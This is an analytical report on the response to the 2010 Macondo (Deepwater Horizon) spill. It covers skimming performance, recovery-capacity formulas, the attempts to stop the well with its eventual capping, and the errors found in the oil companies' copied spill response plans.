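At the peak of the Macondo response, more than 3,000 vessels were working in the Gulf, over 800 of them skimming. The Coast Guard's review of preparedness found that the skimmers' total recovery capacity, calculated by the official formula, was far above what BP's plan required.

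The table shows the oil that responders captured, removed or dispersed, as shares of the government's total of 4.9 million barrels. The shares for skimming and burning are Coast Guard estimates, and the rest are calculated from official figures in barrels or gallons.

| Method | Share of the oil | Approximate barrels |
|---|---|---|
| Capture at the well | 16 percent | 800,000 |
| Dispersant from aircraft | 6 to 9 percent | 290,000 to 430,000 |
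| Controlled burning | 5 percent | 245,000 |
| Skimming | 3 to 4 percent | 150,000 to 200,000 |

The dispersant figure is the least certain. It equals 12 to 18.5 gallons of oil for each gallon of dispersant sprayed. The top of that range is close to the ratio BP assumed in its plan, so officials probably calculated the figure from an assumed ratio instead of measuring the result. The table also leaves out the 770,000 gallons of dispersant that responders injected at the wellhead, which broke up oil before it reached the surface.

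Skimmers collected an average of around 2,000 barrels a day over the 87 days of the spill. According to BP's figures for the exploratory well, the equipment BP listed could have collected as much oil as the skimmers did over the whole period in less than ten hours, and the entire Macondo spill in about ten days.

That comparison somewhat understates the skimmers' performance, because much of the oil never came within their reach. BP captured some at the well, and about two million barrels stayed in the deep sea. About two million barrels reached the surface, where some of the oil evaporated, burned or dispersed. Even so, skimmers recovered less than a tenth of the oil that surfaced.

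### Why skimmers collected so little

BSEE attributed the poor result mainly to low encounter rates. The oil rose through almost a mile of water and surfaced over a wide area in a thin layer that soon broke into patches. Skimmer crews spent their time looking for oil thick enough to collect. Aircraft could have guided them to it, but Buchholz and colleagues found that problems with gathering and passing on surveillance data made skimming less effective.

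Storage was also limited. BP's plan named two main contractors, the Marine Spill Response Corporation and the National Response Corporation, on which other oil companies also relied. The Marine Spill Response Corporation had fifteen large response ships, each with room for 4,000 barrels of recovered oil, for a total of 60,000 barrels, or about one day's flow from Macondo. In oil a tenth of an inch thick, as in the earlier example, a ship would encounter 540 barrels an hour and fill its tanks in about seven and a half hours, even if it took on no water.

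In late 2010, *Response/Clean-Up Technology Research & Development and the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill*, a draft staff paper from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, examined why cleanup technology had fallen so far behind drilling technology. The basic designs of booms and skimmers had not changed much, though there had been some progress since the Exxon Valdez spill. Researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, for example, had designed a skimmer surface that could recover up to three times as much oil.

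The staff asked five oil companies what they had spent on cleanup research since 1990. ExxonMobil reported about $60 million over 20 years, or $3 million a year, including work on containing oil at the well. It spent $1.05 billion on all research in 2009. Shell estimated $5 million a year, including its payments to contractors and trade groups. Chevron said it generally did no independent research on spill response, ConocoPhillips did not report such spending separately, and BP said it did not track the amount. The data are incomplete, but the staff's conclusion that the industry spent very little seems right.

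The companies pointed to their support for spill removal organizations, which spent little on research. The Marine Spill Response Corporation (MSRC) had $30 million to $35 million for research in its first five years, then closed the program. The National Response Corporation had no research budget, and its president told the staff that it was "a service provider, not a manufacturer". The value of MSRC's equipment fell steadily from about $325 million in 1990 to $113 million in 2008. Some of that decline may be ordinary depreciation, but the head of the industry association that funds MSRC admitted that MSRC lacked the assets for a spill like Macondo.

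Federal funding for spill research also fell short. The Oil Pollution Act authorized up to $28 million a year for research, but Congress never provided even half of that. Legislators had meant the money to come from a dedicated oil spill fund, but a budget law passed two months after the Act made spill research compete with each agency's other priorities. The Coast Guard's annual research budget fell from $5.6 million in 1993 to $500,000 by 2007. NOAA, which played a major part in the Macondo response, had no funded research program.

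The commission's staff blamed a lack of incentives, since a company could spend a decade or two developing equipment for a catastrophic spill before anyone needed it. The recovery formula probably weakened incentives further. A contractor could raise its official capacity by buying a bigger pump, but got no credit for a wider boom, a larger tank or a better way of finding oil, so the formula gave no reason to fund research into these. Such research could have improved the parts of the system that mattered most at Macondo, although it would not have stopped the oil from spreading out.

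### Did the figure promise recovery?

In *How Much is Enough?*, Caplis, a BSEE official who worked on the agency's new planning measures, argues that no stockpile could recover all the oil from a large offshore blowout. The formula only measures how much fluid a skimmer can handle. When regulators compare that number with the size of a spill, the public concludes that the equipment will remove all the oil, and then condemns the plan when it doesn't. Caplis thinks people should judge a response by what it does about the oil responders can reach.

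BP's wording gives this some support. It wrote that its strategies "may include attempting to skim" and that it would "make every effort" to respond as effectively as possible. In the exploratory-well scenario, it did not promise to recover 491,721 barrels a day or any other amount.

However, the comparison between capacity and spill size comes from the rules, not the public. They require the operator to use its calculated capacity to decide whether it has enough equipment to respond to its worst case. Caplis acknowledges that "a barrel of EDRC [effective daily recovery capacity] for each barrel of oil" became the standard in practice, and that it tends to overestimate what skimmers can recover. The planners are right about the limits of skimming, but those limits are a reason to change the rule, not to consider a plan adequate because its total capacity was larger than its worst case.

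### A measure based on encounter rate

In September 2011 BSEE hired Genwest Systems, a consulting firm, to find a better measure. In a report finished in December 2012, Genwest proposed the estimated recovery system potential, which rates the whole skimming system, not just its pump.

The calculation starts with the area a vessel can sweep in a working period, which the study set at 12 hours. It multiplies this area by the thickness of the oil to get the amount of oil the vessel encounters. It then allows for oil that slips past the boom, water that comes up with the oil, the skimmer's rated capacity, and the time the crew spends unloading full tanks. Genwest used thicknesses of 0.1 inch on the first day of a spill, 0.05 on the second and 0.025 on the third. Genwest chose these values after running more than 400 computer simulations of spreading oil.

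The vessel with a 60-foot sweep would encounter about 6,500 barrels on the first day, 3,200 on the second and 1,600 on the third, before the other deductions. The old formula gives 4,800 every day. That isn't obviously too high for thick, fresh oil, but by the third day it is three times what the vessel could reach.

BSEE asked the National Academies to review Genwest's work. The review by five experts, published as the National Research Council's *A Review of Genwest's Final Report* (2013), found the method sound and much better than the old one. Their main objection was to the oil thicknesses Genwest assumed. Thick oil comes in patches, so a vessel can't stay in it all day, and some field measurements had found thinner slicks. The reviewers wanted a further reduction for patchiness and the option of entering different thicknesses for different spills.

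BSEE declined both. Genwest told the agency that it had already allowed for patchiness and had chosen values suited to very large spills. BSEE also thought more options would make the calculator too complicated for little gain in accuracy. It rejected a suggestion to give results as a range for similar reasons.

Simplicity is a good reason if the purpose is to compare two skimmers, because an error in thickness affects both, but a weaker one if regulators use the result to decide whether an operator has enough equipment. The reviewers thought the calculator would still overstate recovery, which was the main problem with the old formula. BSEE's point about large spills is somewhat persuasive for blowouts, though, because fresh, thick oil may surface near the well every day.

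The reviewers also raised a more basic problem. Operators must plan for adverse weather, which could mean seas so rough that skimming is ineffective or even unsafe, and no measure of skimming capacity is much use in those conditions. The reviewers urged regulators to consider dispersants and burning alongside skimmers. BSEE agreed and later produced calculators for both.

The rated capacity in the old formula comes from the manufacturer, so BSEE also measured how much oil several skimmers could collect in slicks of four thicknesses. Caplis reports that the tests indicated recovery rates drop significantly in thinner oil.

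### Modeled responses to large blowouts

Buchholz and colleagues compared the two measures using the equipment that spill removal organizations had available. Leaving out skimmers that work from the shore, the Gulf's equipment had a capacity of 3,395,450 barrels a day by the old formula and 651,763 by the new one. The old figure is 5.2 times as large. (The study's text puts this at about eight times, but its own table doesn't support that.)

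If BP's equipment was typical, its recovery capacity of 491,721 barrels a day would fall to about 94,000 under the new measure. That is well short of the 250,000 barrels a day in BP's scenario, so the plan would have failed a simple comparison of the two. But 94,000 is still more than Macondo's actual flow of at most 62,000 barrels a day, so a regulator using the new measure could have concluded that BP had enough skimmers for that spill.

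The study also simulated responses to blowouts at the nine hypothetical wells from its first volume. From 100 simulated spills at each well, the researchers chose one that oiled more shoreline than about 95 percent of the others. They first modeled the spill with no response except stopping the well, then added skimmers, dispersants and burning in various combinations.

Skimmers removed between 5 and 56 percent of the oil, according to Caplis. In most scenarios they removed less than 20 percent, even though their capacity was significantly larger than the daily discharge. The share removed was not consistently related to the ratio of capacity to discharge. Weather seemed to matter more, and the best results came from scenarios with long spells of calm. In many of the others, the oil became too thick and sticky within a few days to recover efficiently.

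More skimmers generally helped, but with diminishing returns in bad weather. Adding dispersants almost always reduced oiling more than adding many more skimmers did. The simulations assigned oil to burning first, then skimming, then dispersants, and the researchers cautioned that this order probably affected how much each method appeared to contribute. Dispersants also leave the oil in the sea, so less oil on the surface does not mean that responders recovered more of it.

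Skimming recovered 3 to 4 percent of the oil at Macondo, a smaller share than in any of the simulations. One likely reason is that at least 55 percent of the oil surfaced in every simulated spill, while a large part of Macondo's oil was captured at the well or trapped in the deep sea. The simulations still suggest that Macondo's low recovery was not an anomaly, and that a plan with twice as much recovery capacity as oil could easily fail to recover most of the oil.

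The study recommended that BSEE adopt the new measure and set arrival times, as the Coast Guard does for tankers. For a well 20 to 100 miles offshore with a discharge of more than 100,000 barrels a day, an operator would need 35,000 barrels a day of capacity on scene within 18 hours, 200,000 within 48 hours and 300,000 within 96 hours. The 96-hour requirement is nearly half of all the capacity the study counted in the Gulf.

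The researchers recommended capping the skimming requirement at 300,000 barrels a day, however large the well, because they thought maintaining much more equipment would cost too much for what it achieved. They also recommended that skimming and dispersant capacity together be substantially greater than the discharge, after allowing for weathering. These recommendations conflict for the biggest wells. One of the study's scenarios had a flow of 449,000 barrels a day, but even with the largest dispersant requirement, the total required capacity would be less than 380,000.

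The new measure is not binding, and operators must still calculate their recovery capacity with the 20 percent formula from 1992. BSEE wrote in 2014 that it meant to consider the measure for its response plan rules, and it has put the calculators on its website for anyone to use. In July 2025 BSEE's *Regulatory Agenda* (2025) listed a planned update of those rules but did not mention the measure.

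## Stopping the flow at the seabed

Source control deals with the well rather than with oil that has already escaped. Crews can stop the flow by closing a valve over the well or filling the well with mud and cement. They can also let the well flow and pipe the oil to a ship. At Macondo, BP captured four or five times as much oil this way as skimmers recovered from the surface.

### What the companies had planned

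BP's regional plan contained very little about source control. Waxman (2010), in *Opening Statement of Rep. Henry A. Waxman*, compared it with the plans of four other oil companies for a hearing of the House committee he chaired. Under BP's plan, if neither the operator nor a remote safety system could control the source of a spill, BP would activate its response plan and "assemble a team of technical experts to respond to the situation". ExxonMobil's plan had the same sentence with the company's name changed, and by Waxman's account so did Chevron's and ConocoPhillips's. The sentence is also circular, because the first step it lists is to activate the response plan it comes from.

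Shell gave the committee a separate "Well Control Contingency Plan", which proposed top kills and junk shots. Waxman dismissed the plan because both methods had just failed at Macondo. This was a little unfair, since Shell had at least said how it would try to stop the flow.

Judge Barbier, who heard the federal case against BP, summarized the rest of BP's provisions in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2015). Under these provisions, BP would use remotely operated vehicles to close the blowout preventer, drill a relief well, and assemble its experts.

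The regulations of the time required little more. In a 2006 notice, MMS told operators to "briefly describe" their general procedures for controlling the source of a spill as soon as possible. No rule required an operator to have a capping stack, a set of valves that crews can lower onto a blown-out well, and companies did not usually keep one ready. Barbier found that BP's plan complied with the regulations and industry practice.

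The plaintiffs' brief, excerpted in Daily Kos' *BP Oil Spill Plaintiffs Phase Two Post Trial Brief* (2013), also cites a clause under which nothing in the response plan rules relieves an operator of the duty to "immediately abate the source of a spill". An operator had to stop the flow if a well blew out, but the rules required almost no evidence beforehand that it could.

### Closing the blowout preventer

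*Stopping the Spill*, a draft staff paper from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, is the fullest account of the 87 days. BP and Transocean, which owned the rig, first tried to close the blowout preventer. A remotely operated vehicle can plug a hydraulic hose into a panel on the preventer and pump in fluid to close a ram. The vehicles started work at about 6 p.m. on 21 April, nearly a day after the explosion. A Transocean superintendent testified that BP had held them back for about 20 hours because it feared that a sudden closure would force oil sideways out of the well and into the rock. The fire on the rig may also have kept ships away.

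On 23 April, the day Landry said that no oil was leaking, managers from the companies agreed to leave the preventer alone. BP did not resume its attempts until 25 April, after the leaks in the riser were discovered.

Nearly ten days then passed before a Transocean representative realized that engineers had been working on the wrong part. Transocean had altered the preventer's plumbing without properly recording the change. A panel that should have closed one of the rams instead operated a test ram, which could not hold back oil from the well. Harry Thierens, the BP vice president in charge of the work, wrote in his notes that he had "lost all faith in this BOP stack plumbing". Meanwhile oil and sand were wearing down the preventer's parts, making it harder to close. By 5 May, when BP gave up, it believed that the blind shear ram had partly closed without sealing the well.

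### The dome and the insertion tube

BP next tried to collect the oil. It already owned several steel containment domes, which it had used on shallow-water leaks after Hurricanes Katrina and Rita, and it modified one for deep water in about ten days. The dome weighed 98 tons and stood 40 feet tall. BP planned to set it over the broken end of the riser and pipe the oil from the top of the dome to a ship, the Discoverer Enterprise.

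At the pressure and temperature of the deep sea, natural gas and water combine into slushy crystals called hydrates. BP expected these to clog the dome and planned to circulate warm water through it once it was in place. But the crystals formed while crews were still maneuvering the dome over the leak on 7 May. They blocked the opening, and because hydrates are lighter than water, the dome began to float up toward the ships. Engineers regained control and set it down on the seabed.

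BP had told the Interior Department that the dome's chance of success was "Medium/High". Doug Suttles, its chief operating officer for exploration and production, later said that BP's engineers had put the chance at 50 percent at best. Outside experts told the commission's staff that people in the industry widely expected hydrates to make the dome fail. BP publicly predicted that the dome would collect about 85 percent of the oil, but the ship could process only 15,000 barrels a day, a quarter of the actual flow.

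A simpler device worked better. On 16 May BP pushed a four-inch tube into the end of the riser, far enough to draw up oil and gas without seawater, so hydrates did not form. The tube collected about 22,000 barrels in nine days, or roughly 4 percent of the flow. BP had wider tubes on the seabed by 23 May but never used them, because it was about to try to stop the well altogether.

### The top kill

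In a top kill, crews pump heavy drilling mud into the blowout preventer through pipes on its side. If enough mud goes down the well, its weight holds back the oil, as it does during normal drilling. But the mud enters near the top of a flowing well and can easily leave with the oil. A junk shot helps by partly blocking the way out. Crews pump in pieces of tire rubber, golf balls and similar material, hoping they will lodge in the preventer.

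BP made its attempts between 26 and 28 May. The commission's staff count three attempts, one for each day, while the court's timeline divides the same work into six. BP began by pumping only mud, at up to 53 barrels a minute. The next day it pumped more slowly and fired fifteen junk shots. On the last day it reached 80 barrels a minute, equivalent to more than 115,000 barrels a day, but the well kept flowing.

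BP's vice president of engineering, Paul Tooms, told the staff that the top kill, at the planned pumping rates, was unlikely to work if the well was flowing at more than 15,000 barrels a day. The official estimate was then 5,000, and the true flow was nearly 60,000. Barbier noted that a successful junk shot could have raised the limit, and that one attempt briefly seemed to work. BP's chief executive, Tony Hayward, had publicly put the chance of success at 60 to 70 percent, while one contractor on the job privately thought it "tiny".

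BP told the government that the attempt had probably failed because rupture disks in one of Macondo's steel casings had broken during the blowout, letting the mud escape into the rock. The disks were weak points that would give way under pressure before the casing itself collapsed. If they had broken, closing the well at the top would be dangerous, because trapped oil could leave through the same holes and work its way up to the seabed, where containing it would be nearly impossible. The sediments around Macondo were poorly consolidated and unusually easy to fracture, according to Petroleum News' *The science behind Macondo well capping*. BP had been considering placing a second blowout preventer on top of the first, but on 29 May BP and the government dropped the idea because of this risk. The well flowed for another 47 days.

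Government scientists thought BP's theory was possible but doubted that much mud had escaped that way. Several later told the commission's staff that the flow had probably just been too strong. Bud's Offshore Energy's *Macondo still matters to be resolved* (2021) also attributes the failure to too little pressure, because the mud was too light and was pumped too slowly. That post draws on *Analysis of Well Containment and Control Attempts* (2011), by the Louisiana State University petroleum engineers Tyagi, Smith and Bourgoyne.

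The staff concluded that the low flow estimates of April and May appear to have impeded planning for the dome and especially the top kill, and may have led BP to mistake a strong flow for a damaged well. The District Court found that BP had lied about the flow, and BP had already pleaded guilty to obstructing Congress on the same matter. But Judge Barbier was not persuaded that the lies delayed the capping, because federal officials testified that they had never trusted the figure of 5,000 barrels a day.

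The two findings can both be true, since a bad estimate can do damage even if nobody can prove that BP's lies caused it. But according to the staff paper, engineers from the government's national laboratories used a flow rate of 5,000 barrels a day when they modeled the top kill, which is hard to reconcile with the officials' testimony.

### The top hat

BP went back to collecting oil. A diamond saw had become stuck during an earlier cut, and on 3 June a remotely operated vehicle used shears to cut off the riser just above the blowout preventer. BP had planned to cover the stub with a small dome called a top hat, but the shears left a jagged edge, so it had to use a different top hat. This time it injected methanol to keep hydrates from forming. By 8 June the device was sending nearly 15,000 barrels a day to the Discoverer Enterprise.

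From 16 June a second vessel, the Q4000, drew oil through one of the preventer's side pipes and burned up to 10,000 barrels a day. Together the two ships could handle less than half the flow. BP executives had predicted that first one and then the other would let them collect the "vast majority" of the oil, and Suttles said he was surprised when they didn't. BP blamed a shortage of suitable ships, but a senior Coast Guard official told the staff that BP had not considered ships on charter to other companies until the government pushed it.

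### The capping stack

The capping stack that finally stopped the oil was a smaller version of a blowout preventer, with three rams. BP had discussed a tight-fitting cap within a week of the explosion, but serious planning began only in mid-June. The stack passed its tests on 30 June. Crews rehearsed the installation on land and practiced undoing bolts on a discarded piece of riser on the seabed. They removed the top hat on 10 July and had the stack in place two days later.

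Closing it was a gamble, because nobody knew whether the rupture disks had broken. Scientists advising the government calculated that about 100,000 barrels would have to leak into the rock before oil could reach the seabed. Officials decided to reopen the stack long before that, at 20,000, and agreed on rules for reading the pressure once the well was shut:

- Below 6,000 pounds per square inch, the well was probably badly damaged and BP would have to reopen it within six hours.
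- Between 6,000 and 7,500, there might be a leak, and the well could stay shut for 24 hours.
- Above 7,500, a leak was unlikely and the test could run for the full 48 hours.

BP closed the capping stack on the afternoon of 15 July, and the pressure was just over 6,600 psi and rising slowly. That evening the government's science advisers agreed that oil was leaking into the rock and that BP should reopen the well. Rear Admiral Kevin Cook of the Coast Guard reminded officials that they had foreseen such a reading and had agreed to keep the well shut for 24 hours if it occurred. They accepted his argument, and the well stayed shut.

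Paul Hsieh, a scientist at the US Geological Survey, built a model of the reservoir overnight from a cell phone photograph of the pressure readings. He showed that the well had lost enough oil since April to explain the low pressure without any large leak, and officials kept the stack shut. A page of rules written a few days earlier had stopped them from reopening a sound well, and was more useful than the source control provisions in BP's response plan.

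### The relief wells

A relief well was the only source control method BP named in its Macondo exploration plan. Experts told the commission's staff that a relief well was the only accepted method with a high chance of success. But hitting a narrow target more than two miles below the seabed is slow, and drillers have to stop repeatedly to measure how far away it is.

BP started the first relief well on 2 May, half a mile from Macondo, and a backup two weeks later at the Interior Secretary's insistence. Suttles had expected the relief well to take about 100 days. By early August it was a few feet to one side of Macondo. BP then pumped mud and cement into the capped well from above, which was much easier because the oil had stopped flowing. The relief well reached Macondo on 16 September, and the government declared Macondo dead three days later. If BP had relied only on a relief well, the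 method in its exploration plan, the oil would probably have flowed until at least mid-August.

Apart from that method, the staff wrote, BP had "no available, tested technique to stop a deepwater blowout". The top kill was a standard procedure, but for shallower wells. BP had to invent or adapt almost everything else, and its budget for doing so was effectively unlimited. One contractor recalled that if a machine shop wouldn't put BP's work ahead of other customers' orders, BP bought the shop.

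The plaintiffs thought even this judgment was too lenient. According to their brief, crews had used capping devices in deep water off Malaysia in 1988 and in the eastern Mediterranean in 2004. BP itself had adopted well capping in Alaska in 2001 and certified that capping could halve the length and extent of a blowout. The brief is partisan, but BP's own lawyer conceded at trial that a capping device for deepwater operations had been "feasible and practical". Still, in April 2010 no capping stack designed for a deepwater blowout was ready to use.

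### If BP had built a capping stack in advance

The plaintiffs argued that BP could have shut the well within 24 days if a stack had been available on 20 April. If the flow fell steadily between the government's figures for the start and end of the spill, about 1.5 million barrels would have escaped in that time. About 4.1 million barrels entered the Gulf, so the stack would have kept out 2.6 million, or nearly two-thirds. The court's total was lower, at 3.19 million barrels, according to MarineLink's *BP on Gulf Oil Spill Trial* (2015). With that total, the stack would have kept out about two million barrels, also nearly two-thirds.

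Barbier found that building a stack beforehand, or at least planning for one, would have saved time, but he did not adopt the plaintiffs' figure of 24 days. That figure is probably optimistic, because a finished stack would not have shown whether the well could withstand being closed, which BP was worried about from the first day.

Some of the later delay might never have happened, though, if a capping stack had been ready. The main evidence that the well was damaged was the failure of the top kill, which BP might not have attempted if it had had a stack to use instead. The stack's pressure sensors also helped to settle whether the well was damaged. They were accurate to within 2 pounds per square inch, while the sensor on the blowout preventer could be off by 400.

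Even if BP had closed the well only a month earlier, on 15 June, far less oil would have reached the sea. About 1.6 million barrels came out over that month. The two collection ships could take in at most 25,000 barrels a day, so roughly 900,000 barrels or more went into the sea, over four times what the skimmers recovered during the entire response.

### The case for prevention

Oil executives argued that the best way to deal with a blowout is to prevent it. Rex Tillerson, who ran ExxonMobil, told Congress that his company's focus on "safe operations and risk management" would have prevented the disaster, and John Watson of Chevron defended his company's drilling practices as safe. The argument has considerable merit, since eleven men died before any oil reached the sea, and no capping stack could have saved them. A company with a limited safety budget could reasonably spend most of it on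 keeping wells under control.

BP regarded the blowout preventer as its last line of defense, and the first step in its plan for a blowout was to try to close that same preventer. A deepwater blowout would usually mean that the preventer had already failed, so BP's real backup was a relief well that would take about three months. Hayward testified that BP had ranked such a blowout among its highest risks. The company spent more than $1.6 billion on source control after the accident. It could have built one capping stack in advance, from existing technology, without neglecting prevention.

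### Containment systems since 2010

The industry soon accepted that it needed equipment on standby. As GAO's *Oil and Gas* (2012) describes, operators formed two nonprofit organizations, the Marine Well Containment Company and the Helix Well Containment Group, which can supply capping stacks, other containment equipment and expertise in the Gulf. Sharing equipment also helps address the commission staff's concern that few operators could afford an effort like BP's. Industry groups also began work on a recommended practice for capping stacks, according to the Joint Industry Task Force's *Final Report on Industry Recommendations to Improve Subsea Well Control and Containment* (2012).

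Regulators at first asked operators for more without changing the response plan rules. BSEE reasoned in its *Guidance to Owners and Operators of Offshore Facilities* (2012) that "removing" oil, as the existing rules defined it, already included containing it at the seabed. Reviewers could therefore consider whether an operator was able to obtain and deploy subsea containment equipment. The person in charge of a response also had to have full authority to deploy the equipment. BSEE encouraged operators to arrange supplies for a spill lasting more than 30 days but did not make these "encouraged practices" a condition of approval. In 2016, the Interior Department required access to containment equipment for wells drilled from floating rigs, as part of its drilling rules.

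Keeping a capping stack on standby saves the weeks that BP spent designing and building one, but it doesn't guarantee that crews can reach the well, clear away the wreckage and attach the stack. GAO recommended that the Interior Department set a date for including well containment in its unannounced spill drills, and the department agreed. Such drills can show how quickly a company gets its equipment to sea, but not whether a particular damaged well will hold once the stack is closed, which depends on the well's design. A contractor told the commission's staff that companies designing a well did not normally consider what would happen if they lost control of it, and the staff wanted them to start doing so.

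The argument has returned with BP's Kaskida project, its first new oil field in the Gulf since the spill. The field needs new technology for high pressures and temperatures, according to The Maritime Executive's *Environmental Groups Sue to Block BP's New Ultra-Deepwater Well* (2026). The pressure matters for containment because a capping stack has to withstand it. The Interior Department approved the $5 billion project in March 2026 (Associated Press, 2026), and five environmental groups sued on 20 April, the anniversary of the blowout.

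Lawyers for environmental groups argue in Earthjustice's *Lawsuit Targets Trump Administration Approval of BP’s New Ultra-Deepwater Drilling Project* (2026) that BP did not show it would have the equipment to contain a blowout that could release 4.5 million barrels or more, and that it understated the worst case by at least half a million barrels. BP called the suit unfounded and said it could deliver the project safely and within US regulations, according to Particle News' *Environmental groups sue over Trump approval of BP's Kaskida deepwater project*. The containment claim is about what BP showed before approval and does not establish that the equipment would fail.

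## Shared text and errors in five companies' plans

The large oil companies' response plans shared many passages, including BP's sentence about assembling a team of experts, which ExxonMobil, Chevron and ConocoPhillips also used. In June 2010, with the well still flowing, a House committee compared the plans of those four companies and Shell. Edward Markey, who chaired its energy subcommittee, presented the results at a hearing on 15 June, where executives from all five companies testified. Markey said the plans' content was 90 percent identical, according to the hearing transcript, *Drilling Down on America's Energy Future* (House Energy and Commerce Committee, 2010). The covers had the same pictures in different colors.

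One contractor, The Response Group, wrote all five plans. The firm had about 35 employees, according to the Portland Press Herald. Waxman told the hearing that the firm had described the plans as "cookie cutter."

| Company | Worst-case spill from an exploratory well (barrels a day) | Mentions walruses | Lists a dead expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| BP | 250,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Chevron | Over 200,000 | Yes | No |
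| Shell | Over 200,000 | No | No |
| ExxonMobil | Over 150,000 | Yes | Yes |
| ConocoPhillips | Waxman gave no figure | Yes | Yes |

Markey did not explain how the committee had measured the 90 percent. The committee had asked for the plans only the week before, and each was at least 500 pages long, so the figure is probably rough.

Waxman described the spill sizes as amounts the companies said they could "handle", but they are worst-case discharges, not promises of recovery. BP seems to have blurred the difference too. Cliff Stearns, a Florida Republican, reminded Lamar McKay, the president of BP America, of his testimony in May that BP could handle 300,000 barrels a day, and McKay did not dispute it.

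### Procedures worth copying

Parker Griffith, an Alabama Republican, thought nobody should have been surprised that the plans were alike. He said that airlines have similar disaster plans, emergency rooms treat chest pain in similar ways, and towns copy each other's hurricane plans word for word. Even Wolfarth, in a critical article for the advocacy site PR Watch, saw nothing fundamentally wrong with companies planning similar responses to similar disasters.

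Much of BP's plan is material that any company could reasonably share. The regulations set the format, and every operator in the Gulf has to report spills to the same agencies. BP included blank forms from the Incident Command System, a standard way of organizing an emergency response that American agencies and companies use. Coast Guard officers responding to a spill benefit when BP's forms look like Chevron's. Pages like these increase the overlap between any two plans, which makes the 90 percent figure less damning.

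Griffith's comparison has a weakness, though. Hospitals copy a treatment for chest pain because doctors have used it on many patients and know how often it works. The companies had no such experience with large deepwater blowouts. Five matching plans were therefore no better evidence that the procedures would work than one plan.

The executives' main reply was that the plans were similar because the companies relied on the same resources, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *House panel cites similarities in majors' spill plans* (2010). Rex Tillerson of ExxonMobil went further and called for "a unified plan", on the grounds that the ownership of the well makes no difference.

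It would have been sensible for the industry to openly share one plan, because somebody would have been responsible for it and a correction would have reached every company. Instead, the five companies had separate copies, and each had to find the mistakes in its own.

### Walruses and Peter Lutz

When four plans contain the same strange mistake, somebody has almost certainly copied it, and nobody who knew the subject has checked the copy. A shared correct statement is weaker evidence of copying, because two careful writers can arrive at it independently.

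The plans of BP, ExxonMobil, Chevron and ConocoPhillips all discussed protecting walruses. In ExxonMobil's and Chevron's plans, the walruses appeared on the same page, 11-6. Markey pointed out that walruses had not lived in the Gulf of Mexico for three million years. BP's list of sensitive wildlife also included sea lions, seals and sea otters, according to *Did Anyone Actually Read BP's Oil Spill Response Plan?*, a press release from the environmental group Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER).

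PEER guessed that the list came from planning for the Arctic. The National Commission later traced the wildlife text to NOAA's websites. NOAA has good reason to publish material about Arctic animals because it works in Alaska as well as the Gulf, but whoever copied the text needed to pick out the parts that applied to the Gulf.

Tillerson called the walruses "an embarrassment". He said they came from a larger study of marine mammals used in preparing regional plans, and that regulations prescribed much of a plan's content. John Watson of Chevron also pointed to the MMS's guidelines. These replies explain why the plans had a section on wildlife, but not why four companies filed one that listed animals from another ocean.

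BP's 2009 plan listed Peter Lutz, a sea turtle specialist, as a national wildlife expert, although he had died in 2005, according to CBS News' *BP's Spill Contingency Plans Vastly Inadequate*, which carried an Associated Press analysis of the plan. ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips listed him too.

Tillerson replied that Lutz's work had not died with him, that the University of Miami's marine mammal researchers were still an important resource, and that all the telephone numbers in the plan were valid. James Mulva of ConocoPhillips also said the institution was what mattered, but admitted that the plans needed updating more often.

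Fox News' *BP spill response plans severely flawed*, another version of the Associated Press analysis, reported that Lutz had left Miami almost 20 years earlier to chair the marine biology department at Florida Atlantic University. This undermines the defense, which depends on his having worked at Miami until his death. BP first issued its plan in December 2000, when Lutz was still alive. If his entry was in that version, it was already about ten years out of date.

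The Response Group wrote the text, but the companies were responsible for what they filed. The heading on each page of BP's plan lists a BP manager as the plan's authority and a BP environmental coordinator as its custodian. BP revised the plan in June 2009, more than four years after Lutz's death, but left his name in it. The MMS, which approved all five plans, did not catch these errors either.

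PEER's conclusion that no regulator had seriously read BP's plan goes a little further than the evidence. The walrus in the wildlife list strongly suggests that nobody who knew the Gulf checked that list, but it is little evidence about how closely regulators read the rest of the 580-page plan. BP's arithmetic mistakes in the dispersant scenarios are more worrying, because those pages were supposed to show that the company had enough equipment for its worst case.

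ExxonMobil expanded one part of the standard plan, the section on dealing with the press. Stupak (2010) said in *Opening Statement* that the other four companies had short sections on this, while ExxonMobil had a 40-page appendix with 13 drafted press releases and talking points on more than 65 subjects. Regardless of what had happened, staff were to answer questions about criminal charges by saying that "this was clearly an accident".

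Stupak counted nine pages in ExxonMobil's plan on removing oil and five on protecting wildlife and other resources. Page counts are a crude measure, since a short procedure may be a good one. But the appendix suggests that a company could adapt the standard text when it cared about the subject, and ExxonMobil evidently took less care with the wildlife pages.

### Errors that could have slowed a response

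The plans' references to walruses would have done no harm in an actual spill, because responders would not have looked for them. Someone who tried to call Lutz would have wasted a few minutes, then called one of the several dozen other experts BP listed.

A wrong web address for one of BP's main equipment suppliers was potentially more serious. PEER found that it led to a Japanese home shopping site. It probably wouldn't have delayed the skimmers, because BP's guide for the person in charge had a separate section of contacts for spill removal organizations and told staff to notify MSRC, one of BP's two main contractors, directly.

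Other contact errors attracted less attention but could have done more damage. The Associated Press found that BP had the wrong names and numbers for several marine life specialists at Texas A&M University. The numbers for marine mammal stranding offices in Louisiana and Florida, which help dolphins and other animals that come ashore sick or injured, were no longer in service. A rescuer who found an oiled dolphin might have needed one of these offices quickly. Other agencies could presumably have supplied the right number, so the errors would probably have only delayed help for some animals.

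BP's omissions mattered more than most of its errors. PEER pointed out that the plan had no information about tracking oil below the surface, and BP's instructions for predicting a spill's movement deal with oil on the water. At Macondo, much of the oil never reached the surface. The plan also didn't explain how to keep captured animals from catching diseases while they recovered, which had been a serious risk after the Exxon Valdez spill.

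PEER's complaint that the plan contained no information about weather or ocean conditions is less convincing. BP told responders where to get forecasts, buoy readings and data on currents, which would be more useful in an emergency than old measurements.

BP also depended on The Response Group to predict where oil would drift, and the plan listed identifying "biological resources in the path of the slick" among the firm's services. BP would therefore have asked the firm which animals were in danger, even though the firm's list of Gulf wildlife wrongly included walruses. That list gave little reason to trust the firm's forecasting, though the forecasting may well have been much better.

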